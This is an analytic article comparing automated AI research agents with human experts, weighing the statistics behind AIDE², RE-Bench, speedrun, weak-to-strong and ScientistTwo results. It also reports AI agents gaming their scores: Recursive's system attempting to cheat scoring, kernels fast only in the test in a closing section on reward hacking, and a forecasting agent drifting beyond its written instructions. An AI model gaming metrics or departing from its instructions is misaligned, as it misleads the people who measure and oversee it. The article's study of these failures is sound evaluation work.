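Two agents can tie even if one is better. Within two standard errors, AIDE₈₅ could be anywhere from nearly 3 points worse than AIDE-human on FML-Bench to about 3 points better. A 3-point difference would be large, since AIDE-human is only 4.6 points ahead of AIDE₀. The MLE-Bench result is more informative, since the same calculation puts AIDE₈₅ between 1 point behind and 4 points ahead.

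The earlier agent, AIDE₄₇, scored higher than AIDE₈₅ on MLE-Bench and beat AIDE-human there by 2.6 standard errors. That lead might be real, but the run selected AIDE₈₅ as its best agent. Choosing AIDE₄₇ because of its held-out scores would mean that those scores are no longer a fair test of it.

### One weather model, three runs

AIDE₈₅ gained almost twice as much as AIDE-human on the weather test, but the test seems to measure mainly how often an agent finds one particular improvement. On every seed, AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ arrived at the same family of changes to the core's numerical methods, and their gains were nearly identical. AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each reached a comparable solution on one seed at most. AIDE-human's standard error is large because its three runs went very differently. Gains of 0.79, 0.21 and 0.21, for example, would produce almost exactly its average and standard error.

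Two standard errors is a common threshold for taking a gap seriously, but it assumes a reasonable number of runs. With only three runs, the standard error is itself a rough estimate. Based on a t-test, which accounts for this, equally good agents would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time.

Counting successes across all four agents gives somewhat stronger evidence. The two discovered agents found the improvement in all six of their runs, while the two older agents found it in at most two of six. If all four were equally likely to find it, a split this favorable to the discovered agents would happen about 3% of the time or less. So it is fairly likely that the outer loop made its agents more reliable on this task.

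This is still one task, but it is the only one of the four tests outside the kinds of problem AIDE² used to choose between agents, so AIDE₈₅ had no obvious head start on it. Testing on a dozen unfamiliar scientific programs, with three seeds each, would show far more about how general the improvement is than another thirty runs on the same weather model.

### How strong was AIDE-human?

Beating a human-developed agent means more if that agent is good at the task. The scores of AIDE₀ provide a check, because AIDE₀ is a basic version of the same design without the later engineering. The next table gives each agent's gain over AIDE₀, with the gain in standard errors in brackets.

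| Benchmark | AIDE-human's gain over AIDE₀ | AIDE₈₅'s gain over AIDE₀ |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | −25 (−0.5) | +254 (7.4) |
| MLE-Bench | +0.030 (3.3) | +0.044 (3.5) |
| WeatherBench 2 | +0.142 (0.5) | +0.531 (2.6) |
| FML-Bench | +4.6 (3.4) | +4.9 (3.4) |

On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, AIDE-human scores well above AIDE₀, and AIDE₈₅ ties with AIDE-human. On ALE-Bench and the weather task, AIDE-human has no measurable advantage over AIDE₀, and AIDE₈₅ outperforms AIDE-human. So the outer loop beat the engineers only on the benchmarks where their work had produced no measurable improvement, and roughly matched them on the others.

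Srikanth and colleagues defend AIDE-human as a strong baseline by comparing it with other research agents on FML-Bench. It scored higher than all six in their comparison:

- Karpathy's Autoresearch
- the original AIDE
- OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code
- AIRA, a research agent that also searches over candidate programs
- two versions of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them

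The margins between the leading agents are small relative to the standard error, as Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge, so the exact ranking means little. They also left out AdaptiveSearch, the agent introduced with FML-Bench, because they wanted to compare AIDE-human with agents developed independently of the benchmark. That is a fair reason, but it means AIDE-human's place at the top of the chart doesn't show that it is the best agent on FML-Bench.

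This is good evidence that AIDE-human is a competitive agent for machine-learning research, but no evidence of how good it is at contest problems, where AIDE₈₅ won clearly. Its tie with AIDE₀ suggests that it is only average at those. Comparing AIDE₈₅ with agents that people had designed specifically for programming contests would have been a harder and more interesting test.

AIDE-human also had a different purpose. Weco sells an optimizer that works on whatever code and measure of success a customer supplies. According to Jiang, in *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*, customers use it for work ranging from fraud detection to making GPU kernels faster. They can inspect every experiment and steer a search with their own ideas as it runs. A benchmark in which the agent works alone with $5 doesn't measure any of this.

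AIDE², by contrast, spent eight days selecting agents for high scores on small budgets with Gemini 3 Flash, on tasks that included contest-style problems. ALE-Bench tests nearly the same thing. If Weco's engineers had spent their time on that goal, they might have found and fixed their agent's weakness on such problems. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered agents' complexity could make them harder to deploy, since a production agent has to stay compatible with existing features and infrastructure.

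FML-Bench may have put AIDE₈₅ at a disadvantage by giving every agent 100 steps regardless of cost. AIDE₈₅ couldn't spend the money it saved with shorter prompts on extra attempts. With a dollar limit, it might have come out ahead.

### Why did AIDE-human do so poorly on contest problems?

The search rule is a more likely explanation than long prompts, because AIDE-human's prompts were much shorter than AIDE₀'s and it still scored no higher on ALE-Bench. Srikanth and colleagues plotted the first 60 programs that AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ each wrote for one ALE-Bench problem. Nearly all of AIDE₀'s programs descended from a single draft, while AIDE₈₅ kept developing several approaches. AIDE-human largely shares AIDE₀'s design and may also commit too early to one approach.

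AIDE₈₅'s results also varied less than AIDE-human's on ALE-Bench and the weather task. Its standard error was about a quarter of AIDE-human's on ALE-Bench, and the difference was far greater on the weather task. This fits the same explanation, since an agent that tries several approaches depends less on how good its first draft happens to be. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, AIDE₈₅'s results were no more consistent than AIDE-human's.

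All of this is inferred from a plot of one problem and a few averages. A direct test would put AIDE₈₅'s search rule into AIDE-human, change nothing else and rerun ALE-Bench. If most of the 279-point gap disappeared, that would suggest the gap came mainly from one fairly standard feature that the engineers had not included in two years of work.

### What went into the two years and the eight days

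Both figures are calendar time. Weco incorporated in 2023, and AI Engineer (2026) reports that it had been operating for about two and a half years when its chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, spoke at the 2026 World's Fair conference, so the two years of development cover most of the company's existence. Srikanth and colleagues don't say how many people worked on AIDE-human or for how many hours. Some of the effort presumably went into making it dependable for customers.

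The models also changed during those years. When OpenAI tested AIDE on MLE-Bench in 2024, the models it used included o1-preview, which is now several generations old. Engineers who maintain an agent over that period have to keep adapting it to new models, and some of what they build for one model becomes unnecessary with the next. AIDE² had to suit only one inner-loop model for all eight days.

The eight-day run also depended on a lot of earlier human work. People at Weco had developed AIDE₀'s basic design, chosen the tasks, written or adapted the scoring code and set the budgets. All 99 proposals for rewriting AIDE₀ came from AIDE-human, the product of the two years of expert work used as the comparison.

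Starting with existing code, tests and tools doesn't make the result worthless, but it changes what the result shows. A defender of the comparison could reply that human engineers inherit these things too. If someone joined Weco today, nobody would subtract the company's history from that person's achievements. But a new engineer's first eight days would be compared with someone else's eight days, not with the two years that produced the tools.

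The original AIDE had done well on MLE-Bench, but Weco removed machine-learning features from it to create the starting point, AIDE₀. Some of AIDE₈₅'s gain over AIDE₀ on that benchmark may therefore come from restoring those features. Testing the original AIDE under the same $5 limit would show how much.

Both discovered agents in these tests also come from the run that accepted the most rewrites. An engineer who started another run might well get a weaker agent after the same amount of time.

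Weco can reasonably claim that eight days of unattended computation produced an agent that does at least about as well as Weco's production agent on these benchmarks. The process relied on an existing design, a good rewriting agent and a set of scored tasks. That is a useful result for a company in Weco's position, but it is much weaker than claiming that a machine did two years of research in eight days.

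### The comparison that is missing

A fair comparison would give human engineers the same eight days. They would start from AIDE₀, with the same selection tasks and budgets, and could grade up to 99 versions using Gemini 3 Flash. Someone else would then run their final agent and AIDE₈₅ on the held-out benchmarks. Several teams would have to take part, because results would vary between teams just as an agent's results vary between seeds. Some teams should have AI coding assistants, because most engineers now use them, and a comparison only with people who write all their code by hand would favor the automated system.

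Srikanth and colleagues did not run such an experiment, probably in part because of the cost. A team that graded as many versions would need about as much computation as another full run, plus salaries.

METR's *AI R D Evaluation Report* shows that whether AI agents or human experts do better can depend on how much time they get. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, gave both groups the same machine-learning engineering problems and equal time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. Those were 2024 agents, and current ones are much stronger. But testing at several time limits is still useful, because any single limit would have given a misleading answer.

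The same could be true of AIDE² and a team of engineers. An automated loop can test an idea every two hours around the clock, which should give it an early lead. Engineers might spend the first week understanding why AIDE₀ fails and only then start to make progress. The loop could be ahead after eight days but behind after a month, or it could stay ahead throughout. The existing results can't distinguish these possibilities.

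Two cheaper experiments would also help. One is to start the outer loop from AIDE-human instead of AIDE₀. If the loop then found improvements that held up on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, it would have improved on the engineers' work on the benchmarks where that work had made a difference. AIDE₈₅ has not clearly done this.

The other is to run AIDE-human with stronger models. Weco tested only AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. Since those two scored about the same on MLE-Bench with Fable 5, AIDE-human might have done as well as either. A customer who can afford the best model has no published result showing which of Weco's agents to use with it.

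## How do other automated research systems compare with human experts?

Other automated research systems have also outperformed people on some measure, but the people differed between comparisons: recruited experts with eight hours each, contributors to a public leaderboard, two researchers with a week, and researchers represented by their published papers. Unlike AIDE², these systems produced training scripts, GPU kernels or research methods, the kinds of output an inner loop produces. None of these comparisons tests an agent that another agent has rewritten.

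### Equal conditions for people and agents

The METR experiment described above, RE-Bench, comes closest to the comparison that Weco did not run. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, reports 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts on seven machine-learning problems. Every participant, human or AI, received a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score their progress. METR chose the problems and the metrics.

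The problems include speeding up a GPU kernel, fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions, and building a harness that helps a language model solve programming-contest problems in Rust. The last is a small version of what the outer loop does in AIDE². The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts and matched or beat METR's own strong solution in 24%.

The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in an inner loop with a harness that people had written. They tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most attempts scored close to zero, but occasionally one did very well. On one problem, both models produced kernels that ran faster than any from the nine experts who worked on it.

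Because results are so uneven, it makes sense to give an agent several attempts and count the best one. An agent with eight hours could make four two-hour attempts, for example. Wijk and colleagues scored people the same way. The human score behind the experts' twofold lead at 32 hours is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts, and no one worked for the full 32 hours. A group of four is more likely than one person to include somebody with the right idea, so the result is weak evidence about whether a single expert would keep improving over 32 hours.

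METR has since tested more recent public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure progress partly by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original figures showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and the November update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

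A time horizon differs from RE-Bench's comparison because it measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes humans, without counting the model's own time or spending. For the longest of the new tasks, the human time is an estimate. Even so, progress has been so fast that the 2024 result, in which experts overtook agents after about eight hours, may no longer hold. The models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

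### A leaderboard as the human side

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Entrants all use the same text and eight H100 GPUs, and they build on the current record's code. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the record time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, over 82 records.

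METR (2026) sorted those records by depth and origin. Some came from changes that took little thought, such as upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that the training script uses. Others applied a technique from an existing paper. A few introduced real inventions, such as Muon, a new *optimizer* (the rule that decides how each training step changes the model's weights).

In June 2026 the company Recursive reported that its automated system had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. That is a margin of 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%, over the previous record. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* gives two other results:

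- On a fixed-budget benchmark based on Karpathy's autoresearch, the loss fell from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. The new script reaches the old loss 1.3 times as fast.
- On SOL-ExecBench, a set of 235 GPU kernels, the system reached an average score of 0.754. A score of 0.5 means as fast as optimized PyTorch code, and 1.0 is the theoretical limit.

besthub.dev's *Recursive AI's First Results* says the system cut the remaining distance to the limit by 18% on the kernels, which implies a previous best of about 0.70. It also reports attempts to cheat the scoring on all three benchmarks.

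Recursive used metrics that others had created, though it chose benchmarks with clear scores and relatively little random variation. Only the speedrun offers much of a comparison with human experts. Karpathy designed autoresearch for agents to run, so the previous best on that benchmark probably came from an agent too. All three results are improvements in what an inner loop produces, and they don't measure whether Recursive's system improved its own way of doing research.

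Describing the speedrun result as a machine beating two years of human work would be misleading, because the contributors are volunteers and the two years are how long the contest has been open. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records, a few of them with AI agents doing the work.

METR estimated how much labor the records took by interviewing two of the most active contributors and, separately, asking Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the effort behind each record. According to The Decoder, both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speedup, and the contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR (2026) estimates that the next 1% would cost "very roughly" $2,500 in human labor.

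METR estimates the human labor in the whole contest at about $250,000, or some 1,700 hours at its assumed rate of $150 an hour. That is about ten months of full-time work for one person, or little more than a week for each of the 36 contributors. Recursive's 2.8% margin would correspond to about 45 hours of human work, or $7,000. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the margin would still represent a few weeks of one person's time at most.

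METR used the same contest to compare the cost of agents and people. Six models each started from a record set in March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run, including GPU time. Careful checking confirmed improvements of about 1.5% from Opus 4.8 and about 1% from GPT-5.5, but none from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labor would buy an improvement of about 4%, not counting GPU costs.

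Agents did better on small budgets. METR calls the budget at which people become the better value the *expenditure horizon*, and it ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. METR did not test any of the models released over the summer, such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, which have turned out to be much better at this sort of work.

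### 153 runs of one problem

Prime Intellect, a company that builds infrastructure for training AI, ran 18 models on a variant called the optimizer speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants may change the optimizer but not the model's architecture, and a better method can win even if each step takes longer to compute (Bakouch, 2026, *the era of (auto) research*). This makes the contest more like research and less like performance engineering.

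Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs, the longest of which lasted more than eight days. Each run used a machine with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents received a tuned training script that reaches the target loss in 3,290 steps. The best human entry reaches it in 2,600, although the contest had not yet accepted that entry. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries.

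The table shows the best run for some of the models. The human record takes 690 fewer steps than the starting script, and the last column shows the share of that reduction the agent achieved.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
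| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 | 7% |

The best run finished 126 steps short of the human record. Two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 at that point, so their order could easily have been reversed. Fable 5's lead of 224 steps over GPT-5.5 is about four times the typical gap between runs of the same model, and almost certainly reflects a real difference between the models.

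The final results are harder to compare because Fable 5 ran three times as long as Opus 5. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. A single run would probably do worse. The human record is also a selected result, since a leaderboard shows the best entry and none of the failures.

Other differences favored the people, who could read new papers and each other's entries, while the agents had only what their models had learned in training. Prime Intellect also had a stricter standard of proof. The contest had accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, but the script needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test. If the human record also needed 40 extra steps, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap instead of 82%.

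Almost all the models found the same useful ideas, and none came up with a fundamentally new method. They differed mainly in how well they ran their experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after a bad result on one seed, or blamed the idea for their own bug. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful kind of normalization because it had made a scaling mistake. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and retried failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that were harmful alone but helped when combined.

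The agents' instructions included a slightly too high estimate of the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself instead of relying on the estimate, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42, it also noticed that the same recipe gives slightly different results on the same seed, because GPUs don't repeat their calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knew about it could compare two recipes on the same seed and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

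Habits like these could in principle go into a harness, where even a weaker model would have to follow them. But this was an inner-loop experiment, and Prime Intellect was not trying to find the best harness. In the one direct comparison near the top of its results, Kimi K3 reached 2,974 steps in its usual harness and 2,930 in Prime Intellect's, a difference that could well be chance.

A related test by the company Intology produced a much lower estimate. Prime Intellect reports that agents in that test had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, also without the internet, and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on NanoGPT. The two tests used different models, time limits and periods of human progress, and a percentage of human progress means little without these details. In Prime Intellect's test, the choice of model alone moves the figure from 7% to 82%.

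### Two researchers and a week

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher has the largest gap between its score and people's. It works on a problem from AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, those people will sometimes give them wrong answers to learn from. Researchers simulate this situation with two language models. A weak "teacher" labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger "student" learns the task from those labels. The aim is for the student to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

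The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that reaches 80% has a PGR of 1.

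In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

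The two sides may have cost about the same, so the comparison is reasonably fair on cost, leaving aside the computing time that the two authors used. If the authors worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The agents had seven times as many working hours for that money.

However, Wen and colleagues were preparing baselines, so they tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Wen and colleagues also chose the problem, the data and the metric. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which makes 0.97 a public score. The researchers concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set". The agents clearly found much better methods than the four baselines, but two researchers who spent the week looking for a new method might have scored well above 0.23.

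The agents also had some human guidance. In the main experiment, each of the nine started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions. They improved more slowly and ended with a lower PGR. AIDE₈₅'s five named strategies deal with a similar problem inside a single agent.

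During development, people revised these agents by hand, doing the outer loop's job of trying different setups and keeping what worked. They found that a fixed sequence of steps (propose an idea, write a plan, run a quick test, train in full) did worse than letting the agents organize their own work. Agents following the fixed sequence would rush into full training, while agents left alone would first run a small experiment to check the assumption behind their idea. People also tried three ways for the agents to share findings, and the best was to copy everything into each agent's own files, where it could browse. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary.

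The researchers then tested whether two of the agents' ideas worked on new tasks, judging solutions to math problems and to coding problems. They allowed themselves to adjust settings but not the methods. The best idea worked on both tasks. The second worked on math but failed on code because it relies on the student's own first guesses, which are much worse on code.

The test on a larger model was less encouraging. Wen and colleagues applied another of the top ideas, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original setting, to Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based partly on the teacher's confidence and partly on which answer the untrained student leans towards. It corrects the labels, trains the student on them and then repeats the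 process with the improved student.

The researchers suspect that their method of getting the larger model's preferences between replies was too crude, because the preferences it produced were too weak to correct many labels. They may be right, and one failed attempt is little evidence against the discoveries as a whole. But for now, the agents' large advantage over people applies only to small models.

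### Published papers as the opponent

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compare ScientistTwo, a system from Google, with research that people had already finished. They gave it 107 problems from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. The system lists a paper's limitations and proposes ways to overcome them. It tests the ideas on part of the data, then runs the promising ones on all of it. Then it removes components of the best idea one at a time to see which ones help, writes a paper, and revises it in response to a simulated review.

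The system beat the original method on 86 of the 107 problems, or 80%. The average improvement over those 86 successes was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. In a subset of 33 successful problems, each took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

Nam and colleagues describe this as outperforming the "human state of the art", which in practice is the method in the paper that ScientistTwo received as input. Its authors had to devise the method and stopped when it was good enough to publish, whereas ScientistTwo started with the finished version and kept going until it had beaten that method or run out of attempts. The authors had no chance to respond, and no other expert tried to improve the method with the same time and money.

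*ScientistTwo* describes research "without human intervention", but the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that people supplied the problems, datasets and metrics. Choosing what to measure is a large part of research, and here the original authors had already done it.

Beating a published method by a small amount may not be very hard. An earlier system, AutoSOTA, improved on 105 papers by a median of 2.7%. Nam and colleagues examined five of its changes and found that each was an edit to the settings, at most a few lines long. Many published methods could probably be improved this way, because the researchers had limited time for tuning.

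ScientistTwo seems to do more than that. On 33 papers that both systems improved, its median gain was 7.0%, compared with 3.7% for AutoSOTA. On another four papers it did worse, with 2.2% against AutoSOTA's 5.0%. It can also build on its own results. Starting from a human method for a text-processing problem, it found a 10.9% improvement. When given its own method as input, it found a further 9.6%, and a third round added another 8.2%. Only the method improved over these rounds, because the same version of ScientistTwo ran all three.

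Human experts only judged ScientistTwo's papers and did not compete with it on the same research tasks. Nine experienced reviewers compared 33 of its papers with accepted human-written papers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means equally good. The overall average was 3.0. The reviewers slightly preferred the human papers for the soundness of their methods (2.9) and ScientistTwo's for their choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5).

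An automated reviewer that was not used in developing ScientistTwo gave an average score of 6.1 out of 10 to 64 papers that the ICML conference had selected as spotlights. ScientistTwo beat the methods in 49 of those papers, but its own papers about these improvements averaged 5.7.

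## Are the measured gains real, or luck and gaming?

The overall improvement in AIDE² is too large to be luck, but some of the seven steps that produced it may not have been improvements. Many other results in this field are harder to trust. Some researchers ran their system only three times. Others tried many candidates and reported the best score, which partly reflects luck. Agents that work towards a score also sometimes find a way to raise it without doing the job any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

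### Five times better in three repeats

*Bilevel Autoresearch*, which came out in March 2026, reports that an outer loop made Karpathy's training loop five times as effective. After every ten experiments, the outer loop reads the inner loop's code and the record of what it has tried, suggests search methods from other fields, picks one and writes Python code for it. If the new code loads without an error, it replaces the old code in the middle of the search. Otherwise the system restores a backup. Every level uses the same DeepSeek model.

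The experiment compared four set-ups, with three repeats of 30 experiments each. Two include the layer described earlier that can only freeze settings and give advice. The table shows the change in loss in bits per byte, so more negative is better. The last column gives the average and standard deviation.

| Set-up | Repeat 1 | Repeat 2 | Repeat 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.011 | −0.009 ± 0.002 |
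| With advice | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.006 ± 0.006 |
| With advice and new code | −0.065 | −0.011 | −0.058 | −0.045 ± 0.030 |
| With new code only | −0.001 | −0.063 | −0.039 | −0.034 ± 0.031 |

"Five times" comes from dividing 0.045 by 0.009. To see how much it could owe to chance, one can use a *Welch t-test*, which compares two averages when one group varies much more than the other. It divides the gap between the averages by the standard error of the gap:

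$$t = \frac{0.0447 - 0.0093}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.0294^2}{3} + \dfrac{0.0015^2}{3}}} \approx \frac{0.035}{0.017} \approx 2.1$$

With dozens of repeats, a value of 2.1 would pass the usual 5% threshold. Here, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the full system's three results, so two equally good set-ups would differ by at least this much about 17% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the full system's advantage runs from −0.04 to 0.11, so the full system could be worse.

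Three repeats per group are too few for any result to be very convincing. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every run of one system beat every run of the other, a test based on ranks would give a 10% probability of one system or the other winning that completely by chance. *Bilevel Autoresearch* acknowledges that reliable estimates need at least ten repeats. If ten repeats had given the same averages and spreads, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured arising by chance would have been under 1%.

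All four large gains in the table came from reducing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its weights. On the GPU in this experiment, smaller batches allowed more updates in five minutes. The plain loop first tried a larger batch, discarded it, and then spent most of its time repeatedly proposing the same two edits. The advice layer froze the batch size after the failed increase, which also ruled out a decrease.

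The comparison therefore depends on how often each set-up finds the smaller batch. The two set-ups with a code-writing loop found it in four of six runs, and the other two set-ups never did. If all the set-ups were equally likely to find it, a split this favorable to code-writing would happen about 3% of the time.

But in the set-up with new code and no advice, the system never successfully applied the code it had written, and two of the three runs found the smaller batch anyway. Of the three runs in which new code took effect, two found the smaller batch, compared with two of the other nine. Chance would produce an imbalance like that about 24% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can write a new search method and install it in a running loop, but it is weak evidence that doing so helps.

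The outer loop also used extra computation. Each repeat included two sessions, and each session took four model calls and about three minutes. That is little more than the time needed for one more experiment, and one more experiment would hardly have helped a loop that was repeating itself. The small number of repeats is a much bigger problem for the fivefold claim.

### The best of 99 candidates

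Suppose 99 agents are equally good, and someone grades each of them once. The grades differ by chance, and the agent with the highest grade looks better than it is. If $\mu$ is the agents' true ability and $\sigma$ is the typical chance error in one grade, the highest of $n$ grades is on average about

$$\mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n - 0.375}{n + 0.25}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $p$ of the results below it. The best of 10 equal agents looks about 1.5σ better than it is, the best of 99 about 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2σ.

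AIDE² graded up to 99 rewrites, and its best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so 0.005 is a reasonable guess for the chance error in one grade. If 99 rewrites were all no better than AIDE₀, chance would then put the best one ahead by about 0.0125. The rise of 0.075 is six times as large. For luck to explain all of it, the chance error would have to be about 0.03, which doesn't fit with calling only the smallest differences noise. The gains on external benchmarks, which were not used to select rewrites, also show that most of the rise is real.

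The number of accepted rewrites is much weaker evidence. Srikanth and colleagues treat repeated acceptances as a sign of sustained improvement, because one good rewrite could be a fluke. But a loop that keeps every new best will accept rewrites even when all the agents are equally good. The second agent has a one in two chance of beating the first, the third has a one in three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Over 100 agents, the expected number of acceptances is

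$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

Weco accepted seven, two and four rewrites in its three runs, an average of 4.3. Even the run with seven could be luck, since chance alone would produce seven or more accepted rewrites in about 11% of runs.

This comparison is a little unfair to AIDE², because many real rewrites are worse than the incumbent and would rarely win by luck. Lucky acceptances also mostly happen early, while the bar is still low. From step 28 onwards, luck alone would produce about 1.3 acceptances, but the main run had five. So some of the later rewrites were probably real improvements, though we can't tell which ones from the acceptances alone.

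An accepted rewrite raised the grade by 0.011 on average. If each grade has a chance error of 0.005, the gap between two grades has a standard error of 0.005 × √2, or about 0.007. The average step is then only about 1.6 standard errors, and some steps must have been smaller. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are within one standard error of each other on three of the four external benchmarks, and AIDE₈₅ is clearly ahead only on ALE-Bench, which suggests that progress slowed near the end.

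Accepting a rewrite that earned a high grade by luck does more damage in an outer loop than in an ordinary experiment, because later rewrites build on it. Later rewrites also have to beat its inflated grade, so the loop may reject real improvements. Srikanth and colleagues point out that one noisy comparison can derail the rest of the search.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. Chance may also explain some of these cases, without any overfitting to the public data. If a rewrite is just as good as the incumbent, two noisy scores will sometimes rank the two in opposite orders.

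People can exploit selection too. In the optimizer speedrun, an entrant could run the same recipe on many seeds and submit the luckiest result. Prime Intellect calls this "seed hacking" and notes that entries have to clear a statistical noise floor to prevent it.

### Three forecasting rules meet new data

The simplest way to find out how much of a gain came from selection is to test the result on data that didn't exist during the search. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) came close to doing this. It used a version of Karpathy's loop to look for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area, a task where the simple average is notoriously hard to beat.

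Claude Code ran three separate searches, totaling 661 experiments. It scored each rule on 65 quarters between 2000 and 2016. After the searches, Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the final rules on those 36 quarters. The table gives each rule's error as a fraction of the simple average's error, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The last column is the probability that a rule no better than the simple average would do this well on the later data.

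| Search | Experiments | Error, 2000–2016 | Error, 2017–2025 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 18% |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 13% |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 85% |

On the later data, two of the three rules still beat the simple average and also beat the best methods from the study Shin started with. But all three did worse than they had during the search. The second rule's 49% advantage shrank to 19%, and the third rule's 19% advantage became a 9% disadvantage. The third rule had looked better than the first during the search, so nobody could have predicted from the search scores which rule would fail.

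Even the two successes are uncertain. With only 36 quarters, the test has little statistical power, and Shin recommends treating the probabilities as descriptive. The model may also have learned something about the economy after 2016 from its training data, even though it was not given the later figures. Shin therefore calls the later data a guardrail rather than proof.

A milder problem, visible in the logs but not in the scores, is that all three searches drifted away from the original method as easy gains ran out. The written instructions told the agent to find a way of tuning that method and not to combine it with others, but they also encouraged it to try radical ideas if it got stuck. The second search ended up ranking forecasters by recent accuracy and correcting for their latest error. Without that correction, its advantage on the later data falls from 19% to 1%. The resulting rule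 is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't answer Shin's question about how to tune the original method.

### Kernels that are fast only in the test

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether the agents from AIDE² had become more or less prone to reward hacking. They used GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used to choose the agents. Each agent had 20 steps to make a kernel faster, and the only speed it saw was that of the kernel running alone on a fixed input. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains either a small language model or one of two image models.

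A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original when run alone, but either lost more than half of that speedup or crashed inside the training program. The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, with speeds averaged over three seeds.

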